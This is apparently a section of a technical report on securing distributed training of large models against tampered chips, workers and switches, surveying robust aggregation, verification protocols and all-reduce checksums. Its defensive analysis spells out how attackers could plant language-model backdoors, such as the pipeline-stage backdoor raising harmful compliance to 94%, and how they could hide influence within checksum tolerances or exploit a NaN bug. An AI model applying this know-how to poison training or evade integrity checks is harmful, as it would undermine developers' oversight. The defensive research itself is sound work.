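DETOX also made each step up to three times faster, because the server had fewer gradients to aggregate and aggregation had been the slowest part.

These gains matter less against a backdoor. DETOX assigns workers to groups once for the whole run, so a group with a corrupted majority can send false gradients at every step. The robust rule then compares that group's gradient with others computed from different batches, where small changes can again go unnoticed among the normal differences between gradients.

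### When the attacker knows the assignment

Fixed groups are especially weak if the attacker can choose which workers to corrupt. Two corrupted workers in the same group of three control its vote. In a cluster of 15 workers, that gives them 20% of the gradients, more than the 13% they would supply without redundancy.

*ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) assigns each task to several workers so that no two workers share more than one task. For 15 workers, it splits the batch into 25 tasks and lays them out on a five-by-five grid. It fills the grid with five symbols so that each appears once in every row and column, an arrangement called a Latin square. Each symbol stands for one worker, which computes the tasks where its symbol appears. Three such squares, each with its own five workers, give every task three workers. The squares are chosen so that any two symbols from different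 squares coincide in exactly one cell. For instance, the first worker gets tasks 0, 9, 13, 17 and 21, and the sixth gets 0, 8, 11, 19 and 22, so task 0 is the only one for which they hold two of the three copies.

The table shows the largest share of gradients that an attacker with full knowledge of the assignment can falsify.

| Corrupted workers out of 15 | No redundancy | Fixed groups of three | ByzShield |
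|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% |

ByzShield takes the coordinate-wise median of the gradients that win the votes. It always does better than fixed groups, but with six or more corrupted workers it does worse than using no redundancy. In image-classification tests against the strongest attacks, its accuracy averaged about 20% higher than that of earlier methods.

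*Aspis* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2021) goes further and uses the copies to identify the corrupted workers. It gives every possible group of three workers a different task. With seven workers, there are 35 tasks, and each pair of workers has five in common. The server links two workers if they agree on all their common tasks. Honest workers always agree, so they form a set in which every pair is linked. If the corrupted workers act independently, the largest such set consists of the honest workers, and the server ignores all workers outside it.

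Colluding workers can defeat this. If three of the seven are corrupted, they can return the same false values but contradict only three of the four honest workers. They and the fourth honest worker then form a fully linked set of four, the same size as the honest set, and the server cannot choose between them. Aspis then falls back on voting and the median. The attackers hold the majority in ten tasks that they can falsify without contradicting the fourth honest worker. That is 29% of the 35 tasks, compared with 43% without redundancy.

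Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy report that Aspis improved accuracy by about 30% over many earlier methods and cut the share of corrupted gradients by 16% to 99%. But neither Aspis's task assignment nor ByzShield's scales well to a large cluster. For 128 workers in groups of three, Aspis would need 341,376 tasks per step, while the illustrative cluster has only 1,024 sequences to divide among them. ByzShield's grid for 129 workers would need 1,849 tasks, and each worker would send 43 full-size gradients instead of one.

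### Redundancy with approximate answers

Other researchers use redundant computation to make honest gradients more alike, without comparing exact copies. In *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026), each of N workers computes d of the N gradients in every step and sends their average to a server, which applies a robust rule. The server reassigns the tasks at random each step. Li, Xiao and Skoglund had earlier combined redundant data with robust rules for the same reason.

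With N = 100 and d = 20, the variance among honest messages falls to (N − d)/(d(N − 1)), or about 4% of its original value. Most of this reduction comes from ordinary averaging, since averaging 20 independent batches would reduce the variance to 5%. The standard deviation falls to about a fifth, which leaves an attacker about a fifth as much room for each change. That room disappears only when every worker computes every gradient.

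In a simulated linear regression with 20 of 100 workers corrupted, Li and colleagues' method nearly matched DRACO's training loss with 20 gradients per worker instead of the 41 DRACO needs. A second version compresses each message by sending a random selection of its entries, scaled up to compensate for those left out. With 30 workers corrupted, three gradients per worker and 30 of every 100 entries sent, this version combined with nearest neighbour mixing achieved a lower loss than the other compressed methods. Li and colleagues consider DRACO incompatible with compression. Random compression would make honest copies differ unless the workers made the same random choices. The tests used a model with 100 parameters and an attack that reversed gradients, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would limit a backdoor in a language model.

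### Chips with the same alteration

An attacker who tampers with chips at the factory may alter thousands of them in the same way. If every copy of a gradient is computed on altered chips, a pattern in the training data that triggers one chip triggers them all. They compute the same false gradient, and the vote accepts it. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy's attackers also win votes by producing most of the copies, but they have to coordinate. Altered chips don't need to communicate, because identical deterministic circuits produce the same false gradient from the same inputs.

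Random faults are much easier to catch, because two faulty chips are very unlikely to make the same mistake on the same batch.

Chips from different suppliers would be less likely to have been tampered with in the same way. But different designs usually round differently, so copies of a gradient from untampered chips would no longer match exactly. Engineers would have to accept small differences, and an attacker could hide a change within them. The tolerance could still be much narrower than the spread between gradients from different batches.

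When 128 chips share a replica, altered chips scattered at random are less likely to agree. If 1% of all chips are altered and each falsifies only its own slice of the gradient, the server can vote on each slice separately. The chance that at least two of the three chips computing a given slice are altered is about 0.03%. If the altered chips falsified activations instead, most replicas would give wrong answers, and most groups of three replicas would have no honest majority.

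### Random and hidden assignment

An altered chip with access to the list of which workers share a batch could be programmed to falsify gradients only when every worker in the group is compromised. Redrawing the groups at every step and keeping them secret prevents this.

Suppose 12 of 128 replicas are altered and three randomly chosen replicas compute each gradient. When an altered replica sends a false gradient, there is an 83% chance that both partners are honest and outvote it. There is a 16% chance that one partner is colluding, in which case the false gradient wins the vote but the honest copy still differs. In the remaining 0.7% of cases, all three replicas collude and their copies match. A system that keeps the majority result and ignores the minority would discard the evidence of tampering in the second case, so every disagreement should be investigated.

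Hidden assignment also makes partial checking useful. If the server duplicates 1% of gradients at random on honest workers, an attacker who needs 250 false gradients has about an 8% chance of escaping every check. Duplicating 2% reduces the chance to 0.6%. These checks take far less computation than computing every gradient three times, but they only detect tampering. Some false gradients will already have changed the model, so the engineers would have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

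Random assignment cannot help if all the chips are altered, because every partner returns the same false gradient. If half are altered and every gradient is computed twice, ten false gradients would all go unnoticed only about once in a thousand runs. An attacker therefore needs to control nearly all the chips or know which ones will compute the same gradient.

The network can reveal which workers were assigned the same gradient. A switch that carries both copies of an unencrypted gradient can recognise them because they are identical, and then change both in the same way. Comparing short hashes would avoid sending each gradient to a server, but the comparison has to cover the numbers that enter the sum, because an altered chip could calculate the correct gradient, send its hash, and add a different gradient to the all-reduce.

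## Can robust rules run in a large training cluster?

All-reduce gives every worker only the sum of the gradients, but a robust rule needs each gradient separately, so engineers have to change how data moves through the cluster. In a large run, the extra traffic matters more than the extra arithmetic.

### What the traffic costs

If a model has 100 billion parameters and each gradient value takes two bytes, one replica's gradient is 200 gigabytes. A central server that collects the gradients of 128 replicas receives 25.6 terabytes per step, which would take about eight and a half minutes over a single 400-gigabit link. In a ring, each replica sends about 397 gigabytes. If its 128 chips share the work, each chip sends 3.1 gigabytes, which takes about 0.06 seconds over the same kind of link.

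The workers can divide the server's job among themselves. Each worker cuts its gradient into 128 segments of about 1.6 gigabytes and sends the first segment to worker 1, the second to worker 2, and so on. Worker 1 then holds all 128 versions of the first segment, applies the robust rule to them, and sends the result to everyone. Each worker sends 127 segments in the first phase and 127 copies of its finished segment in the second, a total of 397 gigabytes, the same as in the ring. Each worker also needs memory for 128 versions of its segment, which is as much as one more gradient.

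The median and the trimmed mean fit this scheme directly because they treat each parameter separately. Krum scores whole gradients, but the squared distance between two gradients is a sum over parameters, so each worker can compute the distances within its own segment and the workers can add up these partial results. With 128 workers there are only 8,128 pairs, so the extra messages are small.

However, the scheme loses the traffic savings from adding gradients near the chips that compute them. Suppose the 128 workers form 16 groups of eight, each behind its own switch. If each group first adds its eight gradients, the groups exchange only 16 sums, and each group sends 375 gigabytes to the others. If the gradients must stay separate, each group sends about 1,690 gigabytes, even if every finished segment travels to each of the other groups only once. That is 4.5 times as much traffic on the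 links between groups, which are often the slowest.

An aggregating switch has a similar problem. To add gradients, it keeps one running total per parameter, but for a trimmed mean with f = 12 it would also have to keep the 12 highest and 12 lowest values, or 25 numbers instead of one. A switch with only eight workers attached would have to pass on all eight values, so it wouldn't reduce traffic.

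Engineers could add the gradients within each group and apply the robust rule to the 16 group sums, which is a form of bucketing. This works if only one or two replicas are corrupted. With 12 corrupted replicas in random places, about nine of the 16 sums would contain a false gradient on average, so the rule would have no honest majority.

The rule's arithmetic takes little time by comparison. Computing all 8,128 distances for 100 billion parameters takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 150 billion for each of 16,384 chips, which a modern accelerator can do in well under a second. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) analyses a version of Bulyan whose running time grows only linearly with the number of parameters.

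The larger slowdown comes from the honest work that the rule discards. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that, when nobody attacks, their rule makes about (n − 2f)/n as much progress per step as averaging. For n = 128 and f = 12, that is 81%, so a run that takes 100 days with averaging would take about 123. They also argued that attacking simpler robust rules would take roughly 10²⁰ operations per step for a model with a billion parameters, but that figure is for finding the most harmful vector to high precision. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* needs only an average and a standard deviation for each parameter.

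### An all-reduce that checks its workers

Gorbunov and colleagues combined the segment scheme with random checks. They designed it for volunteers who train a model together over the internet, with no trusted server, and who can all read the training data. One step works as follows:

1. Each worker computes a gradient on a batch that a public random number determines, so that any other worker can compute the same gradient later. It cuts the gradient into segments and broadcasts a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each one.
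2. It sends each segment to the worker responsible for it, which compares the segment with the hash.
3. Each worker combines all the versions of its segment by centered clipping, broadcasts a hash of the result, and sends the result to everyone.
4. The workers draw a shared random number. Each one commits to a secret number by broadcasting its hash, and only then do they reveal the secrets and combine them, so nobody can steer the outcome.
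5. The random number picks a few validators and a target for each. A validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing a new one of its own.
6. If a validator reports a false gradient, all the other workers recompute it. They ban the target if the report is right and the validator if it is wrong.

Clipping limits what an attacker can do in one step, and the validators limit how many steps it can corrupt. It matters that the attacker has to commit to a false gradient before anyone knows whether a validator will check it.

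A worker could also compute an honest gradient and then clip its segment incorrectly. In the earlier example, seven of the eight workers sent values near 1.0 and the corrupted one sent 100. If the workers repeat centered clipping with a radius of 0.3 until the result stops changing, the result is 1.043. The clipped differences from that value add up to zero, because the honest ones total −0.3 and the false one contributes +0.3. If the worker responsible for the segment reported 1.10, the differences would add up to −0.4 instead of zero.

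Each worker can compute its own clipped difference, so the group can test the total without exchanging gradients again. For a segment with millions of numbers, each worker broadcasts only the dot product of its difference and a shared random vector, which is a single number. The worker in charge must publish the hash of its result before the workers draw the vector, so it cannot design an error that would pass the test. An accomplice could broadcast a false number to hide the error, but the validators recompute those numbers too.

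For 128 workers, the hashes of all the segments total about half a megabyte per step, negligible next to 397 gigabytes. Gorbunov and colleagues also prove that attackers can add only a limited number of steps to training, because they are eventually banned. Halving the length of the remaining gradient takes 16 times as many steps to overcome ordinary noise but only four times as many to make up for the attackers, so the attackers' effect becomes negligible when the solution must be precise enough.

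### How well the checks worked

In the first experiments, 16 workers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Seven were malicious, behaving honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacking at every step. The other workers usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough against every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*, which required two validators, or an eighth of the computing power. Without an attack, the protocol changed the final accuracy by less than one point. When the attackers acted only once every ten steps, banning them took about ten times longer, but they did less damage at any one time and one validator was enough.

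Gorbunov and colleagues then trained ALBERT-large, a language model whose layers share weights, so there are fewer gradients to send. With 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, and four validators, the workers banned all the attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal curve after about 150 steps.

With 16 machines, a step took 28.6 seconds on average, of which clipping took less than one second on a CPU or less than 0.1 seconds on a GPU. About 24 seconds of the step was communication, so the same overhead would be a larger share of a step in a data centre with a fast network. The language-model tests also left out the two attacks whose gradients are hard to tell from honest ones, because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce in every step.

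In these tests, the loss could recover after a ban, but a backdoor planted before the ban would stay in the model. With one altered replica, 127 honest ones and one validator per step, each false gradient has about a 1 in 128 chance of being checked. The altered replica would then have a 14% chance of sending 250 false gradients before a validator caught it, or a 2% chance with two validators per step.

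If 12 replicas were altered, banning them one at a time would be a poor response, because each could send more than a hundred false gradients before its ban. Together they could send well over a thousand. Engineers in a data centre could instead stop the run at the first confirmed mismatch.

The protocol also assumes that any fault lies with a worker. If a worker receives a segment that doesn't match its hash, it can remove the sender from the run, but only by leaving as well. Among volunteers, the attackers lose at least one member each time this happens. If an altered switch changed the segment on the way, two honest workers would leave and the switch would stay. The hashes still reveal that the data was changed, provided that the accelerators compute and sign them before the data reaches a network card.

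### Counting replicas against chips

In the experiments, each worker was one machine with one GPU. In the illustrative cluster of 16,384 chips, a worker is a replica of 128 chips, and recomputing its gradient takes another 128 chips. Banning a replica with one altered chip would also remove 127 sound chips, unless engineers recorded the intermediate results and used them to find the first chip whose output was wrong.

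When altered chips are scattered at random, the number of corrupted workers rises much faster if each chip spoils its replica's whole gradient (third column) than if it falsifies only its own slice (last column).

| Altered chips | Share of all chips | Corrupted replicas out of 128 | Average false values per slice, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.1 |
| 82 | 0.5% | 61 | 0.6 |
| 164 | 1% | 93 | 1.3 |
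| 819 | 5% | 128 | 6.4 |

At 1%, the worst of the 128 slices would probably have about five false values, so engineers would need to set f for that slice instead of the average one.

Both counts assume that altered chips occur independently. If all the chips come from one supplier, someone who tampers with their design or firmware corrupts every worker at once. If all 128 replicas add the same small shift to their gradients, the shift becomes part of the average, and comparing the gradients cannot remove it. The assumption that most workers are honest is plausible for volunteers who do not know each other, but for chips from one factory it requires trusting that factory.

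Buying from several suppliers gives only limited protection. With two equal suppliers, one bad supplier controls half the replicas, and no rule works. With three, it controls about 43 of 128. The lower limit on κ, the robustness coefficient, is then about 1, so even the best possible rule can make an error as large as the typical distance between an honest gradient and the average. With four suppliers, the limit is 0.5. Each replica would also have to use chips from only one supplier, because mixing suppliers within replicas would put altered chips in every replica.

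Rounding differences between suppliers' chips have little effect on a median, but they change every hash, so validators would have to recompute each gradient on the same chip design that produced it.

### When each participant holds only part of the model

Groups that train over the internet often split the model as well, so that each participant holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. If there is only one copy of a stage, a gradient rule has nothing to compare. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that a participant holding the only copy of a stage can plant a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model, split into four stages, on financial text. The attacker controlled only the second stage and had no access to the model's input or output text.

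Afterwards, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests that contained a trigger word, compared with about 20% after clean training. The validation loss hardly changed. Further safety training reduced the backdoor's success rate to a little over 60%. The attacker needed a copy of the original model and had to know which layers it held, so the experiment tested a well-informed participant rather than a chip that only handles unlabelled numbers.

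*SENTINEL* proposes a check for the data that passes between stages, using trusted machines called verifiers that sit between them. The verifiers keep a running average of what the workers in each stage send, both the activations going forward and the gradients with respect to those activations coming back. For each message, a verifier computes four measures of distance from the running average, including the share of entries whose sign differs. If any measure is far outside its recent range, the verifier flags the worker.

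The verifier bans a worker after five violations, though 100 clean steps reduce the count. It bans a worker immediately for an extreme deviation. One false activation would make every later stage look abnormal, so the verifier also signals the other verifiers not to flag workers at those stages. The running average has to start from honest data, so only trusted workers take part in the first 1,000 steps. Altered chips that behaved normally during those steps would pass as honest.

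In the main tests, 128 workers, arranged as eight replicas of 16 stages, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Two of the eight workers at each stage were malicious. The table gives the share of malicious workers that the verifiers caught and the final validation loss, which was 3.82 without an attack.

| Tampering | Applied to | Caught | Loss without checks | Loss with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
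| All values set to zero | Activations | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Faint noise | Activations | 100% | 7.68 | 3.83 |
| Faint noise | Error signals | 79% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| All signs reversed | Activations | 100% | 4.11 | 3.82 |
| All signs reversed | Error signals | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 10% of signs flipped at random | Activations | 100% | 4.62 | 3.82 |
| 10% of signs flipped at random | Error signals | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

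The checks caught nearly all the tampering that did serious damage but missed several less harmful kinds. The verifiers took about 200 steps on average to ban a worker that added faint noise to the error signals.

Detection became less reliable at larger scale. With 256 workers, the verifiers caught only 26% of the workers that added random noise to their activations, and with a model of 1.2 billion parameters on 64 workers, they caught none. With four billion parameters and 176 workers, they caught 69% of malicious workers under a mix of attacks, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. Computing everything twice caught every attack in these tests but halved the speed, from about 13,000 to 6,500 tokens per second.

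*SENTINEL* includes a proof that workers that stay below the detection threshold can move the final model only a limited distance from a good solution, but the paper explicitly excludes backdoors from its scope.

The method also needs an honest majority at every stage, but the proof that random assignment provides one only works with many replicas. With 128 replicas of 128 stages, up to about 5,000 workers (31%) can be malicious with a 1% risk that some stage lacks an honest majority. With the eight replicas of 16 stages used in the experiments, the same formula gives no guarantee, even at a 10% risk. The experiments avoided this problem by fixing the number of malicious workers at each stage.

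The checks also work alongside robust aggregation. When the researchers replaced the ordinary all-reduce with Krum or Bulyan, with three of eight workers malicious at each stage, the loss was 3.87 or 3.88. In a data centre, however, chips within a replica exchange activations over very fast links, so sending everything through separate verifiers would probably slow training considerably.

### Optimizers that reshape the update

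Most of the theory of robust rules assumes that the server subtracts the combined gradient from the parameters. Muon, a newer optimizer that has done well in training language models, treats each layer's momentum as a matrix and orthogonalises it before applying the update. This keeps the directions in which the matrix acts but gives them all the same strength.

Orthogonalisation can turn a small error in the momentum into a large change in the update. Suppose the honest momentum for a layer is a 2 × 2 matrix with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Exact orthogonalisation turns the diagonal into 1 and 1. If false gradients shift the second entry by −0.2, the diagonal becomes 10 and −0.1, and orthogonalisation turns it into 1 and −1. An error of 2% of the matrix's length has reversed half of the update. But orthogonalisation also prevents a huge false gradient from causing a huge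 step, because it makes every step the same size.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) proves that training can still converge if the server first combines the workers' momentum with a robust rule and then orthogonalises the result. As with other optimizers, momentum reduces the error from sampling noise but not from lasting differences between the workers' data. The proof uses a norm suited to matrices. In the worst case, its bound on the rule's error does not shrink to zero as the number of attackers falls.

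The image tests used 25 simulated workers, five of them corrupted, with very unequal data. The server averaged gradients in pairs and then took an approximate geometric median. On CIFAR-10, the Muon update rule reached 88.0% accuracy without an attack and 74.0% under the strongest attack in the main comparison, while the next best rule reached 41.3% under that attack. The drop in average accuracy concealed much larger drops in individual classes. For the class the model recognised least well, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 25.1%.

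In a harder test, the attacker tried four false gradients against the aggregation rule in each round and used the most harmful one. With plain averaging, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing. With the geometric median, it fell from 88.1% to 36.5%. Under milder attacks, averaging did at least as well as the geometric median.

Malinovsky and colleagues also trained a language model with 38 million parameters on short children's stories, using seven honest workers and two corrupted ones. The table shows perplexity per byte (lower is better).

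| Optimizer | No attack | Shift in a fixed direction | Reversed gradient, five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 5.04 | 7.03 | 8.04 |
| AdamW | 2.27 | 2.36 | 2.32 |
| Muon | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.88 |

Muon gave the best model in every column, but mostly because it was already better without attacks. The attacks raised the perplexity of AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, only slightly more than Muon's. Malinovsky and colleagues describe their experiments as checks of the mechanism on simulated workers and do not claim security in a real deployment. They did not test backdoors, so it is unknown whether orthogonalisation would amplify a small false change in a direction that clean data rarely uses, as the 2 × 2 example suggests it might.

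### Use by frontier developers

No frontier AI developer appears to have reported using a robust aggregation rule in a large training run. Many of these developers use gradient clipping, but it only scales down the sum of all workers' gradients when that sum is unusually large, so it does not limit any one worker's share of it.

Much of the practical work on robust training comes from people who want strangers to train models together. They must assume that some participants will cheat, and they can accept slower training in return for free or cheap computing power. A company that owns all its machines gains little from a rule that discards a fifth of the honest gradients, unless it has a specific reason to distrust its hardware. The largest experiment described here used 256 workers and the largest model had four billion parameters, so a company with such a reason would also have to test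 these methods itself on thousands of chips.

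## Can a checksum show that all-reduce added correctly?

Robust aggregation rules are designed to limit the effect of bad gradients from workers, so they don't protect against a switch that makes errors when adding correct gradients. Checking the addition is a separate, easier problem. Each worker sends only a little extra data, and if the gradients are integers, the check can detect a change of one unit in one entry.

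### Packet codes and encryption

Network packets already carry a checksum, usually a cyclic redundancy check. Its formula is public and uses no secret, so a switch that alters a gradient can recompute the checksum to match. Switches have this ability because they routinely rewrite parts of a packet's header.

Encrypting each link protects the gradients from someone who taps a cable, but not from the switch, which decrypts each packet at one port and encrypts it again at another. End-to-end encryption between the workers would keep the switch from reading the gradients, but then it could not add them. In *HEAR*, Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler (2023) considered giving the switches the keys. When a network chooses routes as it goes, nobody knows in advance which devices will do the adding, so every device would need the keys. Existing systems for in-network aggregation therefore send the data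 unprotected.

### A checksum of the sum

A linear checksum is a weighted sum of a vector's entries. If the weights are r = (r₁, …, r_d), worker i computes

cᵢ = r₁·gᵢ₁ + r₂·gᵢ₂ + … + r_d·gᵢ_d = r · gᵢ

from its own gradient. Multiplication distributes over addition, so

r · (g₁ + … + gₙ) = r · g₁ + … + r · gₙ = c₁ + … + cₙ

Each worker can therefore test the sum it received, S, without having the other gradients. It computes r · S and compares the result with the total of the workers' checksums. In this example, three workers add gradients with two entries each:

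| | Vector | Checksum with weights (1, 1) | Checksum with weights (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | (1, 2) | 3 | 12 |
| Worker 2 | (3, 4) | 7 | 26 |
| Worker 3 | (5, 6) | 11 | 40 |
| Total of the three checksums | | 21 | 78 |
| True sum | (9, 12) | 21 | 78 |
| False sum | (10, 11) | 21 | 75 |

The false sum has one entry too high by 1 and the other too low by 1. These errors cancel when the checksum weights are (1, 1), so the sum passes, but it fails with weights (2, 5).

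If the switch returns S + e instead of the true sum S, the checksum is off by r · e, whatever the gradients were. An attacker who knows the weights r can choose a nonzero error for which r · e is zero, so the check passes. For example, with weights (2, 5), adding the error (5, −2) to the true sum (9, 12) gives (14, 10), and both sums have the checksum 78.

### Secret random weights

The weights therefore have to be unpredictable. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo a prime p, meaning that only the remainder after division by p counts, and the workers draw each weight at random from 0 to p − 1. The attacker picks an error without knowing the weights, and at least one entry of it, e_k, is not a multiple of p. With the other weights fixed, the mismatch is e_k · r_k plus a constant. Because p is prime, exactly one of the p possible values of r_k makes this zero, so the error goes undetected with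 probability 1/p, regardless of its size or how many entries it affects.

For example, with p = 7 and the error (1, −1), the check misses the error only when the two weights are equal, as they are in 7 of the 49 possible pairs. A more realistic prime is 2⁶¹ − 1, about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. If a run made 100,000 checks in each of a million steps, and an attacker falsified every sum, the chance that at least one would go undetected is about 1 in 23 million.

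Processors are fastest at 32-bit arithmetic that wraps around at 2³², but 2³² is not prime. A checksum computed this way would miss a change of 2³¹ in one entry whenever that entry's weight is even, which is half the time.

Storing a random weight for every parameter would take more memory than the gradient. The workers can instead share one random number r and use its powers r, r², r³ and so on as weights. The mismatch is then a polynomial in r, and a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. An error in a chunk of a million entries therefore goes undetected with probability at most 10⁶/p, or about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

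### How the checksums travel

Suppose the workers send their checksums through the same switch as the gradients, and the switch adds both. It could count worker 1 twice and leave out worker 3 in both sums. In the example, the gradient sum becomes (5, 8) and the checksum total becomes 12 + 12 + 26 = 50. With weights (2, 5), the checksum of (5, 8) is also 50, so the false sum passes. The switch doesn't need the weights to do this. If worker 1 had trained on a poisoned batch, the batch's influence would double.

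Each worker should send its checksum separately from its gradient, with an authentication code that covers the worker's identity and the step number. The code stops a switch from altering the checksum, and the step number stops the switch from reusing an old checksum. The checksums are small enough to send over a slower network. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each checksum covers a million of them, a replica sends 100,000 checksums of 8 bytes per step, which is less than a megabyte, alongside 200 gigabytes of gradient. The checksums should also be encrypted, because someone who collects enough gradients and their checksums can solve for the weights used to compute the checksums.

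Every worker has to test its own copy of the sum, because the copies can differ. In a ring, a number corrupted on its way around reaches only some of the workers, and an aggregating switch can send different sums to different workers.

### Rounding

So far the arithmetic has been exact, but gradients are usually floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Because each addition is rounded, the sum can depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) is 258.

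The two sides of the check therefore differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so engineers have to set a tolerance. A change that creates a mismatch smaller than this tolerance passes the check.

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, estimated how large the tolerance has to be for a related check on matrix multiplication in bfloat16. The check sums each row of the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and compares the total with one computed from the original matrices. The standard formula for the tolerance does not apply at this precision, so Khosla ran 20,000 clean multiplications, collected about 80 million row mismatches and extrapolated from the largest ones. The resulting tolerance should give one false alarm in a million multiplications.

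Khosla then flipped randomly chosen bits in the products, 200 times for each row and column of this table, and counted how often the check detected the change.

| Kind of bit | One flip | Four flips |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 78% | 100% |
| Exponent, upper half (sets the number's scale) | 83% | 100% |
| Exponent, lower half | 69% | 98% |
| Mantissa, upper bits (the significant digits) | 5% | 12% |
| Mantissa, lower bits | 0% | 0% |

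Before collecting data, Khosla set a target of catching 90% of single exponent flips, but the check caught 76%. It missed all 600 flips in the lower mantissa bits, including those in tests with two flips. These flips changed a number by 0.4% to 3%.

The tolerance is large compared with the numbers being checked. Khosla filled the matrices with random values between −1 and 1, so a typical entry of the product is about 21, while the tolerance for the total of a row is about 13. An attacker could therefore change a single entry by half its typical size and usually go unnoticed.

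These results come from random bit flips in matrix products on one model of GPU, a Tesla T4. All-reduce uses different arithmetic and would need its own calibration. Khosla also cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, who ran a similar check at higher precision on faulty machines from a production cluster and found that it missed the corruption on 14 of 15.

### What a tolerance could hide in all-reduce

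Suppose a ring adds 128 gradients in bfloat16 and rounds after every addition, and each worker's value for a parameter is mostly noise with standard deviation σ. Rounding then causes an error of about 0.15σ in each entry of the finished sum, or 0.0012σ after dividing by 128. Suppose also that each checksum covers a million entries, and that the tolerance is six times the typical mismatch, about the same margin as Khosla's. With 100,000 checks per step, healthy hardware would raise a false alarm about once in 5,000 steps. If an attacker shifted every entry by 0.3 times the typical rounding error, the checks would raise an alarm about once in 1,000 steps.

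That shift is about an eighth as large as the one a typical poisoned sequence causes in the illustrative cluster, but it acts in every step. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, a simple backdoor needed only about one such sequence every 600 steps. An attacker who knew the right direction could therefore hide more than enough influence for such a backdoor within the tolerance.

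Tracking the average squared mismatch would work better than waiting for alarms. The attacker's shift would raise that average by 9%, while chance moves the average of 100,000 checks by only about 0.5%. But engineers would need to know the normal level very precisely, and it changes as the gradients grow or shrink.

A change concentrated in one entry is harder to detect. A million small rounding errors partly cancel, but they add up to a mismatch about 1,000 times as large as a single error. An attacker can change one entry by that much and stay well within the tolerance. In the example, this shifts that parameter's average by about 1.2σ. If each checksum covered only 1,000 entries, the same attack would shift it by about 0.04σ, and the checksums would add only 0.4% to the traffic.

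A check can miss errors when a single checksum covers too much data. An earlier version of Khosla's check summed the whole matrix before comparing, and it missed the errors in all 1,800 tests with sign or mantissa flips. Comparing row by row caught 155 of 200 single sign flips in the same setup.

Khosla also found a bug that an attacker could exploit. Some flips produced a mismatch that was not a finite number, and the program treated it as below the tolerance. The most extreme corruption therefore passed the check until Khosla changed the rule to flag any such value.

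### Exact sums with integers

A checksum on integers needs no tolerance, because integers add up to the same total in any order. SwitchML, described earlier, already uses integers because, as Sapio and colleagues note, programmable switches can do only simple integer arithmetic on packets. Each worker multiplies its gradient by a scaling factor, rounds the result to integers and sends those. The system adjusts the scaling factor during training, and Sapio and colleagues describe the loss of precision as negligible.

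This makes an exact check possible. Each worker rounds its gradient once, before computing the checksum, and nothing needs rounding afterwards. If the switch adds correctly, the two sides match, so any difference means something is wrong. With secret weights modulo a large prime, the check would catch a change of one unit in one entry as reliably as a huge one.

The sum has to fit in the integer format. With 32-bit integers and 128 workers, each worker's values must stay within about ±16.8 million, or the total could overflow. The check would catch an overflow, because the wrapped total would no longer match the checksums. With 16-bit integers, each worker would have only about 256 steps on either side of zero, which is coarse for a gradient. Engineers who now send two-byte gradients would probably have to switch to 32-bit integers, which would double their traffic.

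The same method works without a special switch, because accelerators in a ring can also add integers, which makes the check exact. Adding in 32-bit floating point would need the same traffic and make the rounding errors about 65,000 times smaller than in bfloat16, but it would not remove them.

### Adding encrypted gradients

HEAR, by Chrapek and colleagues, lets a switch add gradients it cannot read. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. For integers, each worker adds secret numbers, called pads, that cancel in the total.

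Suppose the three workers add the first entries of their gradients, 1, 3 and 5, with arithmetic that wraps around at 16. Their secret pads are 7, 12 and 4. Workers 1 and 2 each add their own pad to their entry and subtract the next worker's pad, while worker 3 only adds its own.

- Worker 1 sends 1 + 7 − 12 = −4, which wraps to 12.
- Worker 2 sends 3 + 12 − 4 = 11.
- Worker 3 sends 5 + 4 = 9.

The switch adds these to get 32, which wraps to 0. Each worker then subtracts the one remaining pad, 7, and gets −7, which wraps to 9, the correct sum. The pads change for every entry and every all-reduce, so the numbers the switch handles look random.

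For integers, this encryption does not lengthen messages or require new hardware. On a supercomputer, using up to 1,152 processes on 32 machines, integer all-reduce kept about 80% of its normal throughput. In simulations of one training step, encryption added 31% to the time for ResNet-152, an image classifier, and 3% to 17.5% for three other models, including GPT-3.

The floating-point version is less attractive because it has a weaker security guarantee, requires changes to the adder circuits, and loses some precision unless each number in the messages is a couple of bits longer.

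HEAR provides secrecy but not integrity. In the example, the switch could add 1 to the encrypted total. The workers would subtract 7 from 1 to get −6, which wraps to 10, and would accept 10 as the sum. The switch would have raised the sum by exactly 1 without knowing any of the numbers. Chrapek and colleagues acknowledge that homomorphic encryption is "malleable by design" and includes no integrity checks.

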